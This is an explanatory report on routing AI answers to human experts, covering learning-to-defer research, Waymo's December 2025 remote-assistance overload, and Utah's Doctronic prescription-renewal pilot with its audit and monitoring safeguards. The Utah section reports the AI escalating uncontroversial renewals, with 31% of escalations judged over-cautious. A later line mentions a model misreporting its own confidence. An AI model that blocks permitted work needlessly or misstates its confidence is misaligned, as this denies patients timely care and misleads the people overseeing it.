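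The value of learning depended on how well agreement among the model's answers predicted accuracy. On NuminaMath, it did so well enough that taking agreement at face value beat the basic version of KL-PBD. On MedMCQA, agreement was almost no guide to accuracy. Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed, so a clinic that trusted perfect agreement on such questions would release a wrong answer in about one case out of five.

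A system with low regret can still make many errors. Low regret means that the system does nearly as well as possible under the penalties the operator has set, and those penalties may favour short queues over correct answers. In a separate test with synthetic data, the researchers raised the penalty for waiting a hundredfold. The average queue fell from 2.8 cases to 0.2 and the share of questions deferred fell from 50% to 23%, but the accuracy of the final answers fell from 91% to 81%.

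All these results assume that the experts are always right. On the medication line, a pharmacist's error would harm the patient and give the system incorrect feedback about the draft. The results also assume that the language model's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. Once KL-PBD has classed a level as reliable, it stops sending drafts at that level for review, so it could miss a decline in accuracy after the supplier updates the model. To check for such a decline, the clinic could have pharmacists read a few randomly chosen drafts each day from those released without review. Reading ten a day would take half an hour and produce 300 reviews over 30 days.

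### Choosing which cases deserve the experts' time

Social networks have had this problem for longer than clinics have. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite Facebook's 2023 figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer a month. They note that platforms typically send a post for review if its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds, and give two reasons why this wastes reviewers' time.

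One reason is that a review does not always help when the average is borderline. Suppose every post of one type does 0.1 units of harm. The average is close to zero, but the platform should clearly remove them all, and a reviewer would add nothing. Now suppose that 90% of posts of another type do 1 unit of good and 10% do 5 units of harm. The average benefit is 0.4, so the platform should keep these posts if it cannot review them, but a reviewer could find the harmful 10%.

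The other reason is that fixed thresholds don't depend on how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm compares the harm a review could prevent with the number of similar posts already waiting. In the example, keeping every post of the second type causes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units of avoidable harm per period, or 5 units if people see each post for ten periods. The simplest version of the rule would send such a post for review only if fewer than five like it were waiting. When a reviewer becomes free, the system picks a post from the type with the longest queue, after adjusting for how long each type takes to review.

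Lykouris and Weng also address selective feedback, but differently from KL-PBD. Their system reserves a place in the queue for a post whose review would teach it the most, even if that post alone would not justify a review. Only one such post can wait at a time, and reviewers take it first, so learning never uses much of their capacity. This resembles the clinic's random checks, except that the system picks the cases it is least sure how to classify.

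The two approaches suit different deployments. Lykouris and Weng's system learns to classify posts and decides the order in which people review them. Saketos and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and do not control the order of review, so their setting is closer to that of a clinic that buys access to a model and answers questions in turn. Their benchmark is also more realistic because it is subject to the same delays as their algorithm, whereas Lykouris and Weng compare their system with an ideal in which experts review each case as soon as it enters the queue. Both papers assume that human reviewers make no mistakes.

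The clinic can also choose the order in which pharmacists answer questions. If they answered the low band first, all 100 of its questions would get a reply the same day, and the backlog would contain only middle-band questions. Patients with those questions would wait longer than they do now, but the model's drafts for them are wrong much less often than those for the low band.

### When everything is deferred at once

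Lykouris and Weng allow for arrivals and staffing that change over time, whereas KL-PBD assumes that questions are independent of each other. Independence makes the workload fairly predictable. If each of 1,000 questions had a 24% chance of deferral, the clinic would expect 240 deferrals a day and would almost never see more than 280. But real deferrals can share a cause, in which case they all arrive together.

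The best-documented example comes from driving software rather than a language model. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. Workers fell behind, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

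Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the first signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and response times lengthened. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of these stops, so the figure does not measure how many requests went unanswered. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

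Much of the burden fell on other people. The city's transportation agency, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. (The agency also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 operated in the area, so it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car.) Waymo's emergency hotline was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one emergency worker waited on hold for 53 minutes.

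Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. A rule that is safe for a small fleet can fail in a large one, because simultaneous requests increase with the size of the fleet while the number of remote workers may not. Waiting was also a poor default because, although stopping at a junction for a few seconds is a reasonable precaution, a car that stays there for several minutes obstructs traffic.

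The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars the information they lacked and reduces requests. The medication line could prepare in a similar way. Suppose a manufacturer recalled a common blood-pressure drug and 400 patients wrote in that afternoon. If the model had no information about the recall and the system deferred every question, answering them one by one would occupy all five pharmacists for more than a day and a half. But most patients would be asking the same question, so an alert could prompt one pharmacist to write an approved answer, which the system could send to everyone whose question it covered.

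### Where there are few specialists

In much of the world, experts are always scarce. Richer countries have more than 80 times as many neurologists as low-income countries, according to a World Health Organization report described by UN News (2025). Nearly 80% of the 50 million people with epilepsy live in low- and middle-income countries, where general clinicians often have to manage the disease without a specialist.

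*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* tests whether a language model could help such clinicians and save the specialists' time for the hardest cases. The researchers used notes on two groups of Ugandan children, 332 in the first and 367 in the second, and asked the model to predict which seizure drugs the treating physician had chosen at each visit. Neurologists who read the model's reasoning found that many of its mistakes came from following Western prescribing habits. The researchers corrected this by having the system draw lessons from its errors on 50 patients in the first group.

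The system's first choice then matched the physician's prescription at 70% of visits in the first group and 75% in the second. The figures rose to 90% and 95% on the half of visits where it was most confident, and to 96% and 99% on the most confident quarter. The signal therefore separated easy cases from hard ones well, even in the second group, which was not used in training.

The system therefore matched the physician on only about 50% to 55% of the visits in the less confident half. A clinic with no specialist could not simply use the model's first choice for those patients. The system was much worse at predicting combinations than single drugs, so many of these patients probably need more than one drug.

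The study measured agreement with a physician's choice, which may have depended on what was in stock or what the family could afford, so these figures do not show that the children would have been better off. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-offs retrospectively to illustrate the trade-off, whereas a clinic would have to fix its cut-off in advance. They state that the system is not validated for prescribing on its own and that a clinician should oversee every recommendation.

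Routing can also only partly offset a shortage of this size. If specialists saw half of the visits instead of all of them, each could cover twice as many patients. For routing alone to make up for an 80-fold shortage, the system would have to handle all but about one visit in 80 without a specialist, and its agreement with physicians would then be close to the overall 70% to 75%. More realistically, the system could help general clinicians with high-confidence cases and give the few available specialists a better-chosen list of patients.

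### A fallible answer now or an expert's answer later

If no expert can take a case, deferring it has the same effect as abstaining. A patient who is told "a specialist will reply" may then be worse off than one who is told "we cannot answer this", because the second patient knows to look elsewhere. The system should check that an expert is available before telling a patient to expect a reply.

When an expert exists but is hard to reach, the clinic has to allow for patients who never get that far. Let g be the chance that a patient gives up before the expert replies, n the cost of going without an answer and d the cost of the delay. With the earlier symbols for the model's error rate (p), the expert's error rate (e), the cost of an error (w) and the cost of a review (v), the model's answer is the better choice when

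pw < v + d + (1 − g)ew + gn

Suppose going without an answer costs $600 on average and the delay does no other harm. A low-band draft costs $250 in expected errors, while deferring costs $55 if no patients give up waiting and $335 if half do. The two options cost the same when about 35% give up. For a middle-band draft, which costs $90 in expected errors, the break-even point is about 6%. The right choice for the same question could therefore differ between a city where almost everyone waits for the reply and a district where many do not.

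Studies of eye screening for people with diabetes offer some evidence on how much a delay matters. The software in these studies reads photographs of the retina and is not a language model, but there is the same choice between an immediate result from a machine and a later one from a person. In Tanzania, patients usually wait two to four weeks for a human grader's result, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*.

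The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence* describes a trial in Rwanda that tested whether waiting for a human grader makes patients less likely to see a specialist. Software identified 275 of 827 patients as needing a specialist, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to hear at once or to wait for the grader's advice. Of those who heard at once, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who had to wait. The difference was barely statistically significant.

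A difference of that size could make up for a less accurate test. If human graders caught 95% of the patients with eye disease and 39.6% of those went to the specialist, about 38 of every 100 patients with the disease would see one. If 51.5% of the patients caught by software went, the software would need to catch only 73% to do as well. This calculation leaves out the healthy people whom the software would refer by mistake, who would take up specialists' time and could bring back the queue.

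Other studies support this but are harder to interpret. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, combined six studies with 20,108 patients and found that the odds of attending were 1.89 times as high with AI. They think instant results are the most likely reason. However, four of the six studies were not randomised, and some counted attendance at the screening while others counted visits to a specialist afterwards. The difference can be very large when AI saves patients a separate trip. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, an American trial, all 81 young people who were offered an AI eye exam during their diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of the 83 who were referred elsewhere had an exam within six months.

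A clinic can sometimes answer quickly and still have an expert check the answer. For advice that is easy to reverse, the medication line could, like CataractBot, send the draft at once, and a pharmacist could check it afterwards. If a patient asks whether to stop her seizure drug, a pharmacist needs to check the answer before she receives it, so her question should go to the front of the pharmacists' queue.

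## What happened when Utah let an AI renew prescriptions?

Around the start of 2026, Utah began letting residents renew certain prescriptions with Doctronic, an AI system that asks about their health and then either approves the renewal or passes the request to a physician. Normally, only licensed professionals may prescribe by law, but Utah relaxed that rule through a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials waive a rule for one company for a limited time and study the results. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) called the programme the first in the country with state approval to let an AI take part in renewal decisions.

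### From request to renewal

Utah and Doctronic signed the terms in October 2025, which are published in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug.

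A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system then searches Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. The system also asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests her drug requires. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI recommends renewal. The table shows what should happen when something goes wrong.

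| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| Surescripts shows a newer dose or schedule | A physician takes the case |
| Answers conflict, the case is too complex, or the drug may be causing harm | A physician takes the case |
| The patient asks for a human | A physician takes the case |
| The pharmacist doubts an AI renewal | The pharmacist can send it to a physician |
| The system cannot confirm her identity or read the label | The system turns her away with an email address for technical support |

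Most of these triggers are rules about the patient's situation. The agreement also mentions "safety thresholds" for complex cases but gives no numbers for them.

Each renewal costs the patient $4. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the company said this fee covers checking identities and retrieving medical records, although the agreement had promised free identity checks. Patients whom the AI does not clear can have a free video visit with a physician.

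### Three phases of review

In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly, and physicians review the next 1,000 patients' cases afterwards. In the third, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

Published accounts disagree about when the first phase ends. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives a total of 250 patients, while Medical Economics gives 250 decisions in each class of drug. The signed agreement has the single total, but the state later changed the rule so that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval.

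The change closes a serious gap, because under the original rule 250 renewals of blood-pressure tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. Still, 250 renewals is a small sample for detecting rare mistakes. By the rule of three, a group with no serious errors in 250 renewals could have a true error rate of about 1.2%. The agreement names several performance measures, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them.

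### The figures from May

Data published in May 2026 showed that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of the pilot's cases and escalated 28%. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. Reviewers judged 69% of the clinical escalations right and 31% over-cautious.

In every 100 cases, that means 72 recommendations, and the first physician would dispute six or seven of them. If all 28 escalations were clinical, about 19 would be right and nine unnecessary. This compares well with the medication line, where the model had already answered about six in seven of the deferred questions correctly. But the two figures measure different things, because a physician can agree with escalating a case without believing that the AI would have got it wrong.

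The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, considered Doctronic overly cautious because it often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. The State of Utah described the same tendency as "good" in its slides. Each view is reasonable at a different stage of the pilot. In the first phase, a physician has to look at every renewal anyway, so an unnecessary escalation adds little work. Once the AI can send renewals itself, each unnecessary escalation uses time that the pilot was supposed to save.

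### Why 97% agreement is a weak test

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement between its AI and human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). This figure counts a recommendation as correct if either of two physicians agreed with it:

agreement = 1 − Pr(both physicians disagree)

If two physicians judged every recommendation independently and each agreed with only 83% of them, at least one would agree with 97%, because both would disagree with 0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 3%. Both would agree with only 69%.

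A bad recommendation is likely to worry both physicians, so their objections are not independent. If the 97% and the 91% describe the same cases, the first physician objected to 9% of recommendations and both objected to 3%. The second physician therefore sided with the AI in two thirds of the cases the first disputed. Some of these may have been ordinary differences of medical opinion, but in others the second physician may have missed a real problem. All of them count as successes in the 97% figure. If a success required both physicians to agree with the AI, the rate could be no higher than 91%.

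The company had an even higher figure before the pilot began. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plans matched doctors' 99.2% of the time. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, so plans could count as matching even when the AI and the doctor disagreed about the diagnosis. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for months.

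A fairer test compares how often doctors disagree with the AI to how often they disagree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies for this comparison, and the state's slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is better evidence than the 97% because it accounts for competent doctors often disagreeing. But if the reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before deciding for themselves, automation bias could have inflated their agreement with it.

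### What happened to 2,317 requests?

Nonalgorithmic also gives figures from an article that the public radio station KUER published with the Utah Investigative Journalism Project on 22 October 2026. The figures come from data Doctronic reported to the state. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

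The published totals do not show how many of the other 1,700 or more requests were deferrals. Some patients may instead have failed the identity check, asked for a drug that was not on the list or abandoned the process.

The May figures suggest that escalation explains only part of the gap. If the AI had assessed all 2,317 requests and recommended renewal in 72% of them, it would have approved about 1,670. Fewer than 600 approvals at that rate would mean it assessed fewer than about 830 requests, and that nearly 1,500 ended before it made any clinical decision. This estimate assumes that the May rate held until September and that a "completed" request is one the AI approved. If it is roughly right, the biggest obstacle for patients was reaching an assessment, and making the AI less cautious would do little to change that.

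Doctronic also reports no adverse events. Under the agreement, the company must report harms "of which Participant becomes aware", so it could miss a patient who goes to her own doctor or an emergency department. Even if it had followed every patient closely, no events in 600 renewals would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 200. Physicians reviewed renewals before they reached the pharmacy for at least the first half of the year, so the record reflects the AI and the physicians together.

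The 13 disputed renewals make up at least 2% of those the AI completed. In the first phase, a reviewer can stop such a renewal before the patient collects the drug. In the second phase, the patient may have been taking the drug for days before anyone objects.

### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the board's head and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. They argued that each refill is a medical decision because it is a chance to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and to confirm that the drug still works. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* quotes their warning that without these checks, patients could stay on outdated treatment for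 months or years.

Alan Smith, who chairs the board, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another source of internal bleeding. Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. The American Medical Association raised similar concerns.

The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It declined to suspend the pilot because, as News From The States reported, physicians were still reviewing every refill. It also said it could change or cancel the programme if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. The physician review was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not answer the board's objection to the next phase, in which the AI would send renewals without prior review.

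Early safety reports supported the state's position. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had reviewed the cases where its AI and the physicians disagreed and rated the risk in each as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

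### The case for easier renewals

The company argues mainly that a difficult renewal can also harm a patient, because she may run out of a drug she needs. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and costs the health system $100 billion. Doctronic adds in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

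The argument is strongest for someone whose blood-pressure tablets run out this week and who cannot see a doctor for a month, because an imperfect check may be safer than a gap in treatment. The national totals are much weaker evidence for this pilot, because people also miss doses when they forget, dislike the side effects or cannot afford the drug, and a quicker renewal would not solve those problems. To measure the benefit, the state would need to know how many of Doctronic's patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine. After three months, the office had favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages, but no robust evidence of benefit.

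A quicker renewal may also replace a useful appointment. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned that patients could lose a chance to receive preventive care, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew each drug before having to see a clinician in person or by video.

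### When the record is missing

*When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 31 August 2026, raised the most serious objection to Utah's escalation rules. Jaiswal and three colleagues noted that public materials did not show that Doctronic could see laboratory results or physicians' notes. According to Nonalgorithmic, they concluded that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not see.

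The ibuprofen patient shows why this matters, and ibuprofen is on Doctronic's list. If she knows about her kidney disease, the interview may reveal it. If a recent blood test showed that her kidneys were failing but nobody has told her, she can answer every question honestly and still get the renewal. The Surescripts check would not help, because it shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, not her kidney function.

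Physician review may fail for the same reason. Of the seven wrong drafts in the medication line's high band, four were for patients with kidney disease. If those patients had not mentioned their kidney disease, a pharmacist who saw only their messages would probably approve all four drafts. If the pharmacist caught the other three errors and made none of their own, they would agree with 697 of the 700 drafts, or 99.6%, and the clinic would think its model was safer than it was. High agreement in Utah is similarly weak evidence about missing records if the reviewers had only the information the AI had collected.

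The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had already examined this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. The memorandum acknowledges that a full health record can contain test results, blood-pressure trends and diagnoses that patients may not volunteer, such as new kidney disease. A doctor's notes may also show that a patient should have stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active in the dispensing data.

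The office considered three policies. It could require Doctronic to obtain the patient's health record or hold a free video appointment before the AI renewed anything. It could make Doctronic recommend one of these steps but let patients decline both and record their reasons. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. It chose the second, partly because the first might exclude people with no regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. But the free appointment would have been open to them too, so the first policy would have excluded only those who refused the appointment or could not manage it.

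The office also pointed out that other parts of the health system often renew drugs with little information. Many doctors approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and pharmacists in Utah can give an emergency refill from their own records. This is a fair reply to critics who compare the AI with an ideal doctor. But the office conceded that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, while the AI has neither advantage. It also accepted that a full record is most useful for long-term conditions, which Doctronic mainly serves.

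Two of the office's other reasons are less convincing. One was that physicians review every renewal in the first phase, but that protection ends when the AI starts working alone. The other was that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic names both as examples of drugs that need blood tests. The memorandum itself proposes test requirements for other drugs on the list.

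Those proposals contain the best answer to the objection. Doctronic would have to ask about signs of bleeding at every refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and of clopidogrel, which prevents clots, and escalate if the patient reported any. It would also need current laboratory results before releasing the drug. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, would need a basic blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at about 90 days.

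A rule of this kind makes a missing test result a reason to escalate. If a patient's kidneys are failing and the AI has no record of it, the AI still escalates the case because it has no recent test showing that they are healthy. The medication line could likewise send a question about ibuprofen to the pharmacist whenever it had no recent kidney test for a patient taking blood-pressure tablets. This would increase the number of deferrals, and it would work only for problems that someone has thought to test for. The AI could still miss a diagnosis in another hospital's notes.

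### How far has the pilot got?

In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every refill, but Perrone reported that the company expected full automation soon. The September figures suggest that most medicines were still far from that point. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals, so if only those count towards the 250 needed for each group, at most two groups could have qualified.

The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the state uses these groups, all nine would need 2,250 renewals in total to finish the first phase. At the pace of the first nine months, that would take almost three years, even if requests were spread evenly among the classes. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026, and the state can grant up to two one-year extensions, so the less common classes might never leave the first phase.

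Outside review has also been slow. Mello at first found no plans for an independent evaluation. The state's slides later listed a third-party evaluation as under way. In November, Nonalgorithmic reported that ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, were reviewing the company's figures.

Volunteers can still do this well if they take a random sample of approved renewals, obtain each patient's full health record with consent, and decide whether the drug was still appropriate before seeing the AI's answer. But if they saw only the interview and the dispensing record, even a perfect result would not answer the *JAMA Internal Medicine* objection.

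## What else does a safe deployment need besides routing?

A failing kidney could not trigger Utah's escalation rules because the AI's records did not mention it. Similarly, on the medication line, seven wrong drafts a day still reach patients from the high band even if both lower bands go to pharmacists. The clinic therefore needs other safeguards for the errors that routing misses.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
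|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope | Questions too dangerous for the model to attempt | Errors on permitted questions |
| Fixed rules | Known dangers, such as signs of an emergency | Dangers nobody thought to list |
| Routing by confidence | Errors in low-scoring drafts | Errors in high-scoring drafts |
| Audits of released answers | High-scoring errors that have reached patients | Rare errors, and errors the auditor lacks the facts to see |
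| Monitoring for distribution shift | New kinds of question, or a changed model | Errors on questions that look familiar |
| Incident reporting | Harm that appears after the reply | Harm that nobody connects with the reply |
| Authority to stop the system | Further harm from a known fault | Faults nobody has noticed |

Scope limits and fixed rules do not depend on the confidence signal. For example, the clinic could bar the model from answering questions about chemotherapy and enforce the limit with separate software, because a conversation can drift from a permitted question to a forbidden one. Fixed rules are most useful where errors cluster. Four of the 35 high-band drafts for patients with kidney disease are wrong, for instance. If the clinic knew which patients had the disease, it could send all 35 drafts to a pharmacist, which would take just under six hours a day and leave one or two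 errors.

Routing by confidence guards against mistakes, not against a model that misreports its own confidence.

### Auditing released answers

Pharmacists normally see only the deferred questions, so the clinic has to check some released answers as well.

Suppose pharmacists read a random 5% of each day's 700 high-band answers, or 35 answers. At an error rate of 1%, they would find about one error every three days. At three minutes per answer, the checks would take an hour and three quarters a day.

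An audit of this size would be slow to reveal a change in the error rate. If the rate doubled to 2%, the line would release 14 wrong answers a day instead of seven, but the auditors would find only about five errors a week, up from two or three. Even at the original rate, they would find five or more in about 10% of weeks, so the clinic needs a higher alarm level to avoid frequent false alarms. The table assumes that the line runs seven days a week, that errors occur independently and that auditors recognise every error they read.

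| Share audited | Checks a day | Reading time a day | Errors in a week that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a normal week | Weekly chance of an alarm once the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 1.75 hours | 6 | 4% | 37% |
| 10% | 70 | 3.5 hours | 10 | 3% | 52% |
| 20% | 140 | 7 hours | 16 | 4% | 82% |

With the 5% audit, a doubling of the error rate would go unnoticed for an average of 2.7 weeks, during which the line would send out about 130 extra wrong answers. About one time in six, it would go unnoticed for more than four weeks. Auditing 20% would cut the average to 1.2 weeks but take up most of one pharmacist's day. Large changes are much easier to spot. If the error rate rose to 5%, even the smallest audit would have a 98% chance of triggering the alarm within a week.

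These figures are too optimistic if the auditors read only the patients' messages, because they would miss errors that involve kidney disease the patient did not mention. If four of the seven daily errors were of this kind, the clinic would estimate its error rate at 0.4% instead of 1%. Auditors therefore need the patients' records, and for some questions they may need to call the patient.

The clinic could also run extra checks on high-risk drugs, but it should count these separately. Mixing them into the random sample would distort the estimate for the whole band.

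### Detecting changes and stopping the system

Monitoring for distribution shift can be faster than an audit because nobody has to mark the answers. The medication line normally defers 300 of its 1,000 daily questions. If the questions are independent, the daily count should almost always fall between about 255 and 345. A day with 400 deferrals would suggest patients were asking about something new or the model's scores had changed. The clinic could also track which drugs patients ask about and in which languages.

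A similar check can work on individual cases. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes comparing each patient's medical image with an AI device's training and testing data before the device analyses it. If the image is very different, the physician can avoid using the device, ask for further validation of its output or give the output less weight. The medication line could likewise defer questions unlike any in its test set. This might catch a question about a rare drug, but not the ibuprofen patient's question, which would look ordinary.

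A supplier can also change its model without telling the clinic. In Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the founder of a firm that helps companies develop medical software says they suggested a nightly performance test to detect such changes. The clinic could run a few hundred questions with approved answers through its system each night. This might reveal by morning a fault that would take weeks to show up in the audit, as long as the fault affected questions like those in the test.

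Incident reports can reveal harm that all these checks miss, such as a patient being admitted to hospital two days after a reply. The American Hospital Association has urged US regulators to update adverse-event reporting to better capture problems specific to AI, including unstable algorithms, according to 24x7. To investigate a report, the clinic would need the patient's message, the draft, its confidence score, the threshold and the model version. Without these, the clinic could not tell whether the signal had failed or somebody had set the threshold too low.

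Someone on duty must also have the authority to stop the system without waiting for a committee or the supplier. Stopping it completely is also risky, because 1,000 questions a day would go to five pharmacists who together can answer only 240. The clinic should therefore prepare smaller steps, such as blocking answers about one drug or returning to an earlier version of the model. If the clinic has to stop everything, it should tell patients that the line is closed and where else they can get help.

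### What to show before launch

A deployer should first produce a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. The curve should come from the clinic's own questions, using marked drafts that were not used to set the threshold, and should include upper bounds on the error rates. A supplier's curve for examination questions would not be an adequate substitute.

Skipping validation may lead to problems after deployment. Coleman (2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI medical devices without validation were more likely to be recalled. But companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways, so the lack of validation may not explain the whole difference.

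The clinic also needs results for each important group of patients, such as those who are pregnant, have kidney disease or write in a second language. Supporting a 1% error limit takes about 300 error-free answers per group, so ten groups would need about 3,000 answers and 150 hours of marking. The clinic could send a group's questions to a pharmacist until it has enough evidence about that group.

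A trial with real experts could have two stages. In the first, called shadow deployment, the system drafts answers to real questions while pharmacists reply to every patient as usual, without seeing the drafts. The clinic can then compare the error rates of the drafts and the pharmacists' replies across all questions, including those in the high band. But shadow deployment cannot show how pharmacists respond to a deferral notice, because they never receive one. In the second stage, pharmacists should therefore handle deferred questions on the real screens with a realistic workload, and the clinic should count omissions separately from harmful advice.

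The clinic must also show that it has enough staff. Suppose it receives 50 hours of deferred questions a day and wants pharmacists to be busy no more than 80% of the time. It would then need 62.5 hours of staffing, or about eight pharmacists instead of five. A day with twice as many deferrals would bring 100 hours of work, so the clinic would also need people on call or a way to answer many similar questions at once.

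The plan should specify what each patient receives at night and at other times when no expert is available. This might be a default reply written by a pharmacist for that class of drug, a realistic time for the full reply, and directions to urgent care. The plan should also specify which doubtful drafts, if any, the system may release when the wait grows too long. The clinic could rehearse the plan by running the line on test messages for an hour with no pharmacist available.

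### How much evidence can wait until after launch?

On 18 August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. In it, the FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this trade-off because a test before launch measures one version of a device at one time, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that static tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave under changing conditions.

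Innolitics also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells regulatory services to device makers and expects the change to save them money. The main drawback is that an audit finds errors only after they reach patients. In 30 days, the line would release 21,000 answers, about 210 of them wrong, and the 5% audit would check 1,050. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has been reluctant in practice to accept this exchange for other devices.

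A limited launch would avoid much of the harm. If the line released only 35 high-band answers a day and pharmacists read all of them the same day, the clinic would collect as much evidence as from the 5% audit while exposing one twentieth as many patients to unreviewed answers. The clinic could release more answers as the evidence accumulated, much as Utah planned to reduce physician review in phases.

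### What the law requires

Neither the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act nor the FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support requires a confidence score for each case or a rule for deferring doubtful ones.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

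- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 does not require providers to supply a confidence signal, though one could help overseers interpret an output or spot a malfunction. It also does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police, migration, border and asylum uses may be exempt. Because legislators required a case-by-case check only for this use, Article 14 probably does not forbid the medication line from releasing 700 unreviewed answers a day. The clinic would still have to show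 that its overall oversight was effective.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extended the deadlines when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date would apply to the medication line if EU law treated it as a high-risk medical device.

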